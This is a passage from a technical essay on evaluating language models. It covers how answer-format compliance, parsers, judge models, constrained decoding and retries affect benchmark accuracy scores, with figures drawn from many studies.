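The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the humans marked GPT-4o right 72.0% of the time and the judge only 62.1%. Nearly all the judge's errors were rejections of right answers, so they lowered the score instead of cancelling out. It rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. It sometimes rejected an answer that was consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference. The error in a model's score is the number of wrong answers accepted minus the number of right answers rejected, as a share of all answers,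 and an agreement rate alone doesn't reveal it.

Some judges are much worse. Jo and colleagues tried several models as judges on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and had humans check 100 verdicts from each of three models. Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 right answers in its sample, and xVerify, a model trained specifically to compare answers, rejected all 23 in its sample. R1-Llama-8B accepted 64 of the 70 wrong answers in its sample, so a model that answered nearly everything wrong would have scored well. A plain text search on Qwen3-32B's restated answers accepted no wrong answers in a sample of 100 and missed ten right ones.

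Jo and colleagues describe these results as bias in the judging models. That seems right for R1-Llama-8B, but Qwen3-32B's result is odd. It gave its own answers a score of 3.1%, while the smaller Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B gave the same answers about 49%. A program has to read the verdict from a judge's formatted reply, and the result would look much the same if that program had misread Qwen3-32B's verdicts.

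Evaluators can limit these errors by using two judges. In *CulturalRiddles*, when two model judges disagreed on an answer, humans disagreed with each other 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed. An evaluator could therefore have people read only the disputed answers, which are also the hardest to mark. Reading only those would not have helped in the legal study if both judges had been too strict in the same way, so evaluators also need to check a sample of the undisputed verdicts.

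Lenient scoring also gives the evaluator more choices, which can affect some models more than others. Liquid AI adapted its parser to the habits of particular models to make the comparison fair. In its results for seven small models, Qwen3-4B has the highest score on MATH 500, a set of competition problems (85.6%), but the lowest on GSM8K, a set of much easier school arithmetic problems (68.5%). The parser may still have missed many of Qwen3-4B's answers to the easier problems, or the model may have run out of space to finish them, but the cause can't be determined without reading the replies.

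## The view that the evaluator should fix the answer's form

Strict and lenient scoring both deal with a badly formatted answer after the model has replied, by deciding how to score it. Some evaluators prefer to make bad formatting impossible. If the software lets a model answer only 0 or 1, every reply is a bare answer and the compliance rate F is 100%. Strict accuracy, content accuracy and accuracy among compliant replies are then equal, and no fallback rule is needed.

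Companies that sell the necessary software, such as .txt, make this case most strongly. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which describes .txt's approach, argues that checking a reply against a specification afterwards can only detect errors, while applying the specification as the model writes prevents them. In *Say What You Mean*, a post on .txt's blog, Kurt argues that the text pattern a parser uses to recognise acceptable answers can also restrict the model to writing one of them, so the evaluator may as well use it during generation.

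Fixing the answer's form has two drawbacks. The test no longer shows whether the model would have followed the format instruction by itself, which defenders of strict scoring want to know. It also forces an answer from a model that would have refused or could only guess, and on a question with two labels a random guess is right half the time. An evaluator who only wants to measure knowledge may accept both drawbacks if the forced answer is the one the model would have given freely, but often the two answers differ.

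### Likelihood scoring

Likelihood scoring picks the allowed answer that the model gives the highest probability. If an answer has several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities, in practice by adding the logarithms. It may also divide the sum by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing long answers.

The evaluator still has to decide what text to compare. For a multiple-choice question, that text could be the letter "C" or the letter followed by the full text of option C. In 2023 this choice caused a public dispute about MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects.

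Users noticed that the LLaMA model at the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the paper that introduced the model. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's evaluation program, while the LLaMA team had adapted code from the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU. Hugging Face found a third version of the MMLU evaluation in HELM, Stanford's evaluation program, and ran all three on the same models.

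All three versions put five solved examples before each question, and their prompts were nearly the same. EleutherAI's left out the line that named the subject and added the word "Choices:". The scoring differed more:

- The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
- HELM let the model write, so the right letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
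- EleutherAI's code, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each a letter followed by its text.

In an example from Hugging Face, the model finds the right letter more probable than the other three, but the word "Zygote" more probable than any of them. The Berkeley code marks the model right, while HELM marks it wrong.

| Model | HELM | EleutherAI | Berkeley |
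|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower under EleutherAI's code and fell behind Falcon-40B. The weakest models scored higher. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored 0.333 under EleutherAI's code but close to 0.25, the score expected from guessing, under the other two versions.

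The large gap probably came from comparing full answers instead of letters, although the small differences between the prompts may have contributed. People sometimes cite this episode as a warning about format failures, but these seem to have had little effect. HELM was the only version that could mark a model down for writing something other than a letter, and its scores were within 2.4 points of the Berkeley scores for all eight models tested. With five examples in the prompt, these models apparently almost always produced a letter.

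Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's program to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began to update the leaderboard. In its post, Hugging Face considered choosing whichever method gives models the highest average score. It identified this as the Berkeley code, although HELM's average over the eight models was slightly higher (0.426 against 0.423). It also warned that restricting the options to four letters might help weak models too much, and that companies with closed models do not always reveal the probabilities.

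### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Chat models made likelihood scoring less reliable. A model trained for conversation may open with "Sure", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D as its first token may have little to do with the answer it goes on to write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option with the most probable first token differs from the option chosen in the model's written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two choices differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six but did not remove it.

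On MMLU, where questions have right answers, the disagreement between first-token and written answers also affected accuracy. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer, and the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of questions. For the second version of Mistral 7B, they disagreed on 10.2% of questions and the scores were almost equal (53.2% and 53.6%).

Two months later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found a larger gap for Google's Gemma-7B, which scored 30.2% when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answers. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter came later. The researchers also read the probabilities at the third token, where the letter usually stood. This made the choices slightly more stable when the question was changed, but still less stable than the written answers.

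Refusals caused some of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the survey questions and all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. First-token scoring still gives it an accuracy on that subject, because one of the four letters always has a higher probability than the others. That number may reflect some knowledge that the refusals hide, but it is wrong as a description of what a user would get from the model.

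Later work shows that the problem persisted in some newer models and nearly disappeared in others. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-4, in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They point out that a reply can begin with a letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Their remedy is prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply. They used "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

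| Model | First token | With an instruction | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1 | 57.0 | 63.9 |

On MMLU, Gemma-2-9B scored little better than guessing without prefilling. On SciQ, a set of science questions, prefilling raised its score from 31.8 to 98.3. Qwen-2-7B hardly changed. An ordinary instruction in the prompt fixed most of Gemma-2-9B's problem but made Ministral worse. Prefilling raised each of the eight models' average score across the paper's benchmarks, although some individual scores fell. Gemma-7B, for example, dropped from 77.5 to 64.3 on a set of moral stories.

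All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in current models. A reasoning model's first token is usually the start of its reasoning, and likelihood scoring makes sense only after the reasoning ends. Jo and colleagues' answer regeneration method compares the option letters at that point.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding lets the model write but blocks every token that would break the format. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero (masking), and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again (renormalising). Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

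- For an allowed token t: P′(t) = P(t) / Z
- For any other token: P′(t) = 0
- Z is the sum of P over all allowed tokens

Suppose that a model must answer 0 or 1 to the question "Is 97 a prime number?" and that its first token has these probabilities:

| First token | Original | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "0" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| "1" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

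Here Z is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and dividing by it gives the last column. If the software picks the most probable token, the model answers 0. Likelihood scoring gives the same result, since masking and renormalising don't change which label is more probable. Constrained decoding therefore has the same first-token problem when each label is a single token. But it also works for longer formats, and the model can write its reasoning before the constraint begins.

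Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, the required format and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the format allows the right answer. Under the constraint, the probability of writing the right answer is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values at each step. Each Z is at most 1, so the division cannot lower the probability. In the example, the probability of a bare "1" rises from 0.15 to 0.375.

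But their proof counts an answer as wrong if it cannot be extracted in the required format, so it applies to strict accuracy. Suppose that "The" always leads to "The answer is 1", and that the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The constraint then more than doubles strict accuracy but halves content accuracy, the share of answers that are right in any wording, from 75% to 37.5%. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement.

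Longer formats add another distortion, because the software checks one token at a time and cannot look ahead. For example, a format might allow only the answers "yes" and "no evidence". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6, but after "no" it would write "evidence" only 1% of the time. Masking forces "evidence" after every "no", so "no evidence" comes out 60% of the time. If the software instead chose between the complete answers in proportion to their probabilities, 0.4 for "yes" and 0.006 for "no evidence", "no evidence" would come out about 1.5% of the time. *The Format Tax* describes several approximate methods for correcting this distortion, because the exact calculation takes too much computation.

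Replies can be invalid even when the format is enforced. In the same study, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. Some of the remaining invalid replies may have reached the length limit before their final bracket.

### Asking again after an invalid reply

An evaluator who can't control the decoding can check each reply and ask again if it is invalid. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Associations to Activations*, a study of how models associate words. In about 12.5 million trials, they gave eight open models a word and a list of 16 candidates, and asked for exactly the two most closely related to it. Each reply had to follow the pattern "output: word1, word2" and could have at most ten tokens.

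After an invalid reply, the program sent a second message, the repair prompt, which repeated the rules and told the model that its last answer had broken them. If the second attempt failed too, the program tried up to five more times, now sampling tokens with some randomness, because a model that always picks the most probable token would repeat its mistake.

| Model | Valid at first (%) | Valid after repair (%) |
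|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 96.9 | 98.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 92.9 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.5 | 97.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.1 | 96.3 |
| Falcon3-10B | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Rnj-1 | 62.3 | 99.0 |

Repair brought seven of the eight models to between 96.3% and 99.0%. A model's rate before repair did not reliably predict its rate afterward. Rnj-1 went from the lowest rate to the highest because repair fixed 97% of its failures, compared with 27% of Mistral-7B's.

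The dottxt case study objects that retries are slow and expensive and may never succeed. Mistral-7B's results support the last point. The added time and expense were probably tolerable here, since 85.3% of replies needed no second attempt, but they would be greater for long answers or a model that fails often.

Retries also change what the evaluation measures. A model that needs seven attempts gets the same credit as one that needs a single attempt, so evaluators should report the first-attempt rate beside the final one, as Schiekiera and colleagues do. The second reply may also contain a different answer. In a test with right and wrong answers, this gives a model with bad formatting a second chance that a model with good formatting doesn't get. A safer repair prompt would include the old reply and ask the model only to reformat it.

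### Whether the required form changes the answer

A format could change a model's answer because the prompt requests it, because software enforces it, or because it leaves the model no room to reason first. Early experiments often varied all three at once.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with three ways of obtaining a structured answer. The first was to ask for a format such as JSON in the prompt. The second was to switch on JSON mode, which they treated as constrained decoding. The third, and most relaxed, was to let the model answer in free text and then ask it to convert its answer into the format. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

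Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. Converting a finished answer to the required format barely lowered accuracy. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it restricted the model to the listed options.

One of the worst results came mostly from the order of the fields rather than from JSON itself. In the Last Letter task, a model joins the last letters of several names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

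Another large drop may be mostly due to parsing errors. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind and 23.4% when it specified the fields. Tam and colleagues list a parsing error rate of 60% for Claude's JSON replies on GSM8K, which would explain nearly all of the 64-point drop. They argue that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses in their study, and that holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell from 74.7% to 49.3% with almost no parsing errors.

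Kurt published his objection in November 2024. His main complaint was that the prompts were not comparable. A JSON-mode prompt for the Last Letter task told the model that it "must use the tool", but it named no tool and never mentioned JSON. He rewrote the prompts and ran Llama 3 8B again:

| Task | Free text | Enforced structure |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last Letter | 0.73 | 0.77 |
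| Shuffled Objects | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Kurt also criticised the use of Claude 3 Haiku, which Tam and colleagues called a "perfect text parser", to extract answers from free text. On one set of their saved Last Letter replies, a strict text pattern gave an accuracy of 0.35, Claude gave 0.57, and a few patterns he wrote by hand gave 0.61.

The criticism of the prompts is convincing. The evidence that structure improves accuracy is weaker, because Kurt tested one small model and the Last Letter test has only 150 questions, so a gain of four points is about six answers. His employer also sells the software. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) agrees that the original study had major flaws but argues that structured output can still reduce performance.

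### Separating the request from the enforcement

Researchers have since varied the request and the enforcement separately. *The Format Tax* compared free-form replies, replies to a prompt that requested a format, and replies to the same prompt with the format enforced. The tests covered mathematics, science and logic puzzles, with formats such as JSON and XML. On average across six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

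Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that accuracy was as high or higher with enforcement. In one test, the model first reasoned freely about a Last Letter question, and a larger model then put the answer into JSON. Enforcing the JSON raised the score from 67.3 to 68.9 for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 89.6 to 91.6 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

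The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *The Format Tax* searched badly formatted replies for an answer, so it measured something close to content accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for an answer they couldn't extract in the required format. As in the example with 97, enforcement can raise strict accuracy even if it slightly lowers content accuracy.

Formatting also does not account for all of the gain that Nguyen and colleagues report. Their constraint for the Last Letter task allowed only answers of exactly four letters, which did part of the task by preventing a model that had miscounted from writing three or five. They tested this kind of rule separately from the plain format and found that it gave the more consistent gains, up to 17.4%. Restricting answers to 0 or 1 has a similar effect on a model that would otherwise have written "I don't know".

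Enforcing a format can still sharply lower the scores of particular models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on competition mathematics in free text. In *The Format Tax*, requesting XML lowered its score by 2.7 points, but settings that enforced XML lowered it by 59.4. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. It didn't have this problem with JSON, which its developers had probably used much more in training.

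### Room to reason

The accuracy loss from requesting a format seems to come largely from shorter reasoning. In *The Format Tax*, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free replies to the same questions, and answers flipped from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. When the models could reason in a hidden scratchpad before they replied, the loss on reasoning tasks nearly disappeared. Answering in free text and reformatting in a second step also recovered most of the loss, significantly improving accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reducing it in two.

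Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) did no worse on average when asked for a specific format, even without the scratchpad. A format request therefore does not always make a model reason worse.

However, the formats in that study included a field for reasoning. A prompt that asks for only 0 or 1 has no such field, so without a hidden scratchpad the model must do all its work before the first token. The result may underestimate what the model can do on questions that take several steps, even if it follows the format perfectly. Small models may do worse even with formats that include a reasoning field. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, handling the brackets and field names can take up a large share of the effort, which could lead to a wrong answer in a valid format that no format checker would catch.

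Nguyen and colleagues tested a way to keep both the reasoning and the fixed form. The model reasons in free text, and the format constraint starts only when it writes a set token that marks the final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments. For a 0-or-1 question, the evaluator would get a bare label at the end of the reply without forcing the model to begin with it.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

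A format can also change which answer a model chooses when no answer is wrong. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models prompts such as "Name a tree." One version asked for one word only, and another asked for the word in JSON. Both allowed only one visible word, so the JSON version did not leave the models less room to reason.

Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were, in bits. An answer scores about 1 if it appears in half of the other models' replies, and about 2 if it appears in a quarter. Asking for JSON lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58, meaning the models' answers became more alike. When told simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% in JSON. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour in none of 20 plain-text replies and in all 20 JSON replies.

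Enforcement again added little. On the 36 models whose providers supported it, the average was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON and 1.53 when the software enforced JSON. XML had about the same effect as JSON, but the effects of YAML and CSV, two other data formats, were not statistically significant. Square brackets around the answer made the models' answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that models learn the effect mainly from training to use software tools, which often communicate in JSON or XML. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment could not test it directly.

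These prompts have no right answers, so the study does not show that JSON makes models less accurate. The study matters most for evaluations of opinions or preferences, where any change in the model's choice changes the result.

The plain version of the prompt also restricts the answer, because it asks for a single word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested the effect of this restriction on a larger set of 105 models by removing the instruction and reading the first answer in each reply. The most common answers mostly stayed the same. Oak made up 94% of trees with the instruction and 95% without it, and blue went from 81% of colours to 77%. Individual models changed more. When the models were ranked by how unusual their answers were, the rankings from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.58. The most common answers also changed where the natural reply was a full name. When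 asked for a painter, the models most often named Picasso with the one-word limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

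## The view that format and correctness need separate scores

Strict scoring gives S, lenient scoring gives C, and a fixed answer form makes the two equal. Other evaluators publish the compliance rate F beside a measure of accuracy. F measures how often a program could use the model's replies, while content accuracy measures how often the model knew the answer. Readers can't work out either from a single total. An S of 60% could mean that the model always kept to the format and was right in 60% of its replies, or that it kept to the format in 60% of its replies and was right in all of those.

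The same ambiguity arises when researchers compare languages. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) tests open models in English and Bengali. A low Bengali score could mean that a model knows less in Bengali or just that its replies don't begin with one of the answer options. The paper therefore gives three figures for each combination of model, dataset and language: exact-match accuracy, the share of replies that begin with no valid option, and the share that a second language model judges equivalent to the reference answer.

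In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required structured formats such as JSON for at least some answers. They treat formatting as an extra task that can distort the measurement of the intended skill. They recommend testing formatting independently and allowing retries, so that readers can distinguish it from skill at the task.

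The two skills do come apart. These figures from *The Format Tax* are for models that received a format request without any enforcement:

| Model | Valid format (%) | Right in any format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 55.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39.3 | 64.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36.1 | 39.5 |

Qwen3-8B has the best formatting of the four and the second-worst accuracy. OLMo 3 7B and SmolLM3 3B break the format about equally often, but their accuracy differs by almost 25 points.

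Publishing only F and C leaves out how often a reply was both correct and in the right format. On average across the study's six models, 55.7% of replies were valid and 57.3% were correct. The share that were both could range from 13.0%, if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, to 55.7%, if every valid reply was correct. An evaluator should therefore also publish S, or publish F and A, which give S when multiplied.

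### FormatBench and training on format alone

FormatBench, which Yao and colleagues released in December 2024, is an early large-scale example of separate scoring. It has 24,483 test items in ten tasks, including multiple-choice questions, acrostic poems and programs for chemical synthesis. The first metric, the format faithfulness rate (F), is the share of replies that pass the benchmark's format checkers. The second, "general quality", depends on the task. For translation, it is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

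GPT-3.5 passed the format checker on 99.0% of multiple-choice questions, 36.2% of sentence-parsing tasks and 5.5% of chemistry programs. A compliance rate measured on one format evidently doesn't predict the rate on another well.

The most informative experiment used caption segmentation, in which a model inserts line and block breaks into subtitles. A line may have at most 42 characters and a block at most two lines. The quality metric is F1, which combines the share of the model's breaks that are correct with the share of the correct breaks that the model found. Llama 3 8B kept to the limits in only 21.6% of its replies but had an F1 of 47.3, so F1 must give credit to replies that exceed the limits.

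Yao and colleagues then trained the model with a method they call ReFF. It uses the checker's result for each reply as the reward, and reinforcement learning makes replies like the rewarded ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The reward depends only on format, so the training doesn't require a set of correct answers.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Compliance (%) | F1 |
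|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.6 | 47.3 |
| Format reward, on the test questions | 95.0 | 46.4 |
| Format reward, on separate training questions | 99.8 | 40.9 |
| Training on correct answers | 38.2 | 63.6 |
| Correct answers, then format reward | 75.5 | 61.6 |

Compliance rose by 73 points in the second row while F1 fell by less than one. The model had learned to count characters but not where a break belongs. A developer who saw only a strict score could easily have mistaken the huge improvement for better captioning. In the third row, a slightly higher compliance rate came with a loss of 6.4 points in F1. Training on correct answers mainly improved the content, and the combination improved both content and compliance.

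Yao and colleagues also found cases where one measure rose while the other fell. In a translation task, the format required the model to use prescribed English terms for certain German words. When Llama 3 reasoned about the checker's error messages and rewrote its translations, compliance rose from 52.3% to 69.2%, but BLEU fell from 32.2 to 13.7. The format reward raised compliance on the same task to 98.2% with a BLEU of 31.0, so the rewriting, rather than the prescribed terms, caused the drop in BLEU.

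The format reward raised compliance on the chemistry programs from 13.3% to 52.6%. In the example Yao and colleagues print, the trained model passes the checker with a short, valid program unrelated to the requested procedure. They did not measure quality on this task because doing so takes expert knowledge. When a compliance rate is published without a content score, a model can therefore score well with output that is well formed but nonsensical.

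### Estimating accuracy regardless of format

Content accuracy is the expensive half of the pair, because someone or something has to read the badly formatted replies. The estimate that Do and colleagues proposed, S / F, avoids this. In their notation, S is the "systematic" score SysE, C is the "true" score TrueE, and F is the percentage FI:

**EstTrueE = SysE × 100 / FI**

In one test, Do and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer MMLU questions with either the letter of an option or its text. With letters, F was 96.6% and S was 66.2%. With text, F was 23.2% and S was 12.7%. The estimator gives 68.6% for letters and 54.9% for text, which reduces the gap from 53.5 points in S to 13.7. The smaller gap is a more believable measure of how the requested format affects a model's knowledge, but the estimate for text assumes that the 77% of replies that failed the format were correct as often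 as the 23% that passed.

Their minimum compliance rate comes from this condition, with F as a fraction:

**F ≥ 1 / (1 + n × (ε / (t × s))²)**

Here n is the number of questions, ε the acceptable margin of error (they use 5 points), s the standard deviation of the scores of compliant replies, and t a constant close to 2. For a model that is right about half the time, the condition requires roughly 66% compliance on 200 questions but only 4% on 10,000. More questions reduce chance error, but not the error that arises when the compliant replies are an unrepresentative group. The condition is therefore most permissive on large benchmarks, even though this second error is just as big there.

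It can also fail on tiny samples. When Do and colleagues told Mistral 7B to put its MMLU answers in triple quotation marks, 0.03% of its replies complied and the estimated accuracy was 100%. If every compliant reply is right, s is zero, so the required compliance rate is also zero.

### When hard questions break the format

Suppose that a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and that it tends to abandon the format when a question is hard:

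| Questions | Compliant replies | Right among these | Other replies | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 hard | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The model's content accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Its accuracy among compliant replies (A) is 110 out of 150, or 73.3%. The model gets 40% of the hard questions right with or without the format, so the difference comes entirely from which questions are left out of the count. A second model that gave the same answers and always kept to the format would have an A of 65%, so ranking by A would put the model with worse formatting about eight points ahead.

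An evaluator who knows which questions are hard can partly correct the bias by measuring accuracy separately on easy and hard questions, then averaging the results. A scores 90% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, which average to the correct 65%. This works only if difficulty is the sole link between formatting and accuracy. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, for example if a model adds explanations mostly when it knows a subject well.

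There is good evidence that missing answers cluster on particular questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave each model 2,131 variants of its questions. One model, Ministral Reasoning, produced no readable answer to 757 of them, including every variant of 23 questions. This pattern would be unlikely if the failures were random.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a similar problem with yes-or-no verdicts when testing whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" answers in a conversation shifts a model's next verdict. Of 84,088 replies, 7.1% were unreadable, but the rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate was also higher without a conversation history (9.7%) than with one (6.3% to 7.4%). Many of the unreadable replies hedged, with openings like "This depends on". Earlier answers shifted verdicts about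 twice as much on items where the model was already uncertain, so leaving out hedged replies may remove some of the items where the shift is largest.

### What unread failures leave open

Without any assumption about the unread replies, it is still possible to say how high or low content accuracy could be. The badly formatted replies make up 1 − F of the total. At worst none of them contains the right answer, and at best all of them do, so:

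**S ≤ C ≤ S + (1 − F)**

If F is 0.90 and A is 0.80, then S is 0.72 and C lies between 0.72 and 0.82. Do and colleagues' estimate would be 0.80, near the top of that range. The width of the range is always 1 − F, so asking more questions doesn't narrow it. The bounds assume that the parser reads every compliant reply correctly, and they don't include sampling error.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the range is 66.2% to 69.6% with option letters and 12.7% to 89.5% with option text. Asking for the text made the replies less usable. These figures don't establish whether it also made the model less accurate, although the estimator suggests a loss of almost 14 points.

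Temkit applied the same idea to a difference between conditions. He first gave every unreadable reply the verdict that would shrink the measured shift most, then the one that would enlarge it most. The shift fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025 in the first case and rose to 0.32 in the second, so its direction stayed the same but its size is quite uncertain. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since all the unreadable replies would have to err the same way.

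Reading the replies that failed the format check narrows the range for C. With 1,000 questions and F at 0.90, there are only 100 to read. Even a random sample of them helps. If 15 out of 25 contain the right answer, the best estimate of C is 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 0.78.

### Different failures need different counts

A compliance rate alone treats very different replies as the same event. These are the main kinds, with examples for the question whether 97 is prime:

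| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator might change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | "The answer is 1" | The parser or the prompt |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that question." | The question, or the provider's filter settings |
| Truncation | Working that stops before the answer | The length limit |
| Contradictory answers | "0. But 97 has no divisors, so 1." | The rule for which answer counts |
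| No answer | A blank reply, or one that never commits | The software, if the request itself failed |

Refusals are easy to mistake for formatting errors. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether models that judge texts give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. One judge declined a quarter of the items in a task built on COVID-19 research, while another declined none. They warn that code which treats refusals as parse failures will report a formatting problem that does not exist. They count a malformed reply as a disagreement, because the model did answer, and exclude refusals. They also report a worst-case score that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

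A refusal can be perfectly formatted. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, retests models after removing the images that some questions need. GPT-5 models sometimes returned valid JSON with an empty answer list and a note that the figure was missing. The benchmark scores this reply as wrong, although it is sensible when the question can't be answered without the image.

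Contradictory replies need an explicit scoring rule. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) marks a question wrong if the reply gives more than one answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models decline unanswerable questions. Its older keyword search counted "The result is 20" as a refusal if an irrelevant warning about an error followed. Its newer rule counts a reply as an answer if it gives a concrete answer near the start, regardless of what follows.

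When a reply is blank, it may be unclear whether the model failed at all. *The LALA Benchmark* had 41 blank replies among the 4,012 responses in its original run and scored them all zero. For four of the six from Gemma 4 26B, the returned data lacked the field that should have held the answer. The records do not fully explain the others.

Evaluators also have to decide how far a reply can depart from the required format and still be scored. In *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), models select sentences as evidence and return their identifiers in JSON. Of 70 runs, 47 followed the whole protocol, but 67 had content that could be scored. The other three were excluded without a score, two of them because the model named a sentence that did not exist. The "valid response rate" could therefore be reported as 67% if it counts only runs that followed the whole protocol, or 96% if it counts every run that could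 be scored.

Even a careful failure log can mislead if it counts some kinds of mistakes more often than others. *EverydayBench* (2026) gives zero to work that violates the required format and records the violation as its own failure type. But it records one deduction for each component of the task, and tasks have 4.3 components on average. A single formatting mistake therefore appears about four times in the failure counts, while a content error in one component appears once.

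### The case for a single ranking

People who choose a model usually want one ranking, and several scores let each developer advertise whichever makes its model look best. *JMed48k* makes a related argument for keeping all 12,484 questions in the total and marking every refusal, unreadable reply and technical error as wrong, because a model could otherwise appear more accurate by not answering difficult questions.

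This is a strong argument against ranking models by A alone, but not against publishing F, which would expose a model that abstained often. Readers can calculate S from F and A and rank the models by it, but they can't recover F and A from S alone. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* uses both totals. It counts unreadable replies as wrong on questions with a right option, but tracks them separately on questions where every option is wrong and the model should abstain.

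*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows that a second score can leave a ranking largely unchanged. The benchmark has groups of four similar, simple questions, and its main score estimates how often a model would answer all four correctly in four attempts each. The ranking of 18 recent models counts refusals, truncations and technical errors as failures, while a second column counts them all as successes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time and lost 4.4 points as a result, but only three pairs of neighbouring models change places when ranked by the second column.

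That stability is largely due to how few answers were missing. Of 58,752 replies, 5,823 failed, and 95% of those failures were wrong answers. Only 271 replies, about 0.5% of the total, failed without an answer. The grader was also a language model instructed to accept equivalent forms, so right answers in unusual forms seldom lost credit. A strict parser could have changed the order much more.

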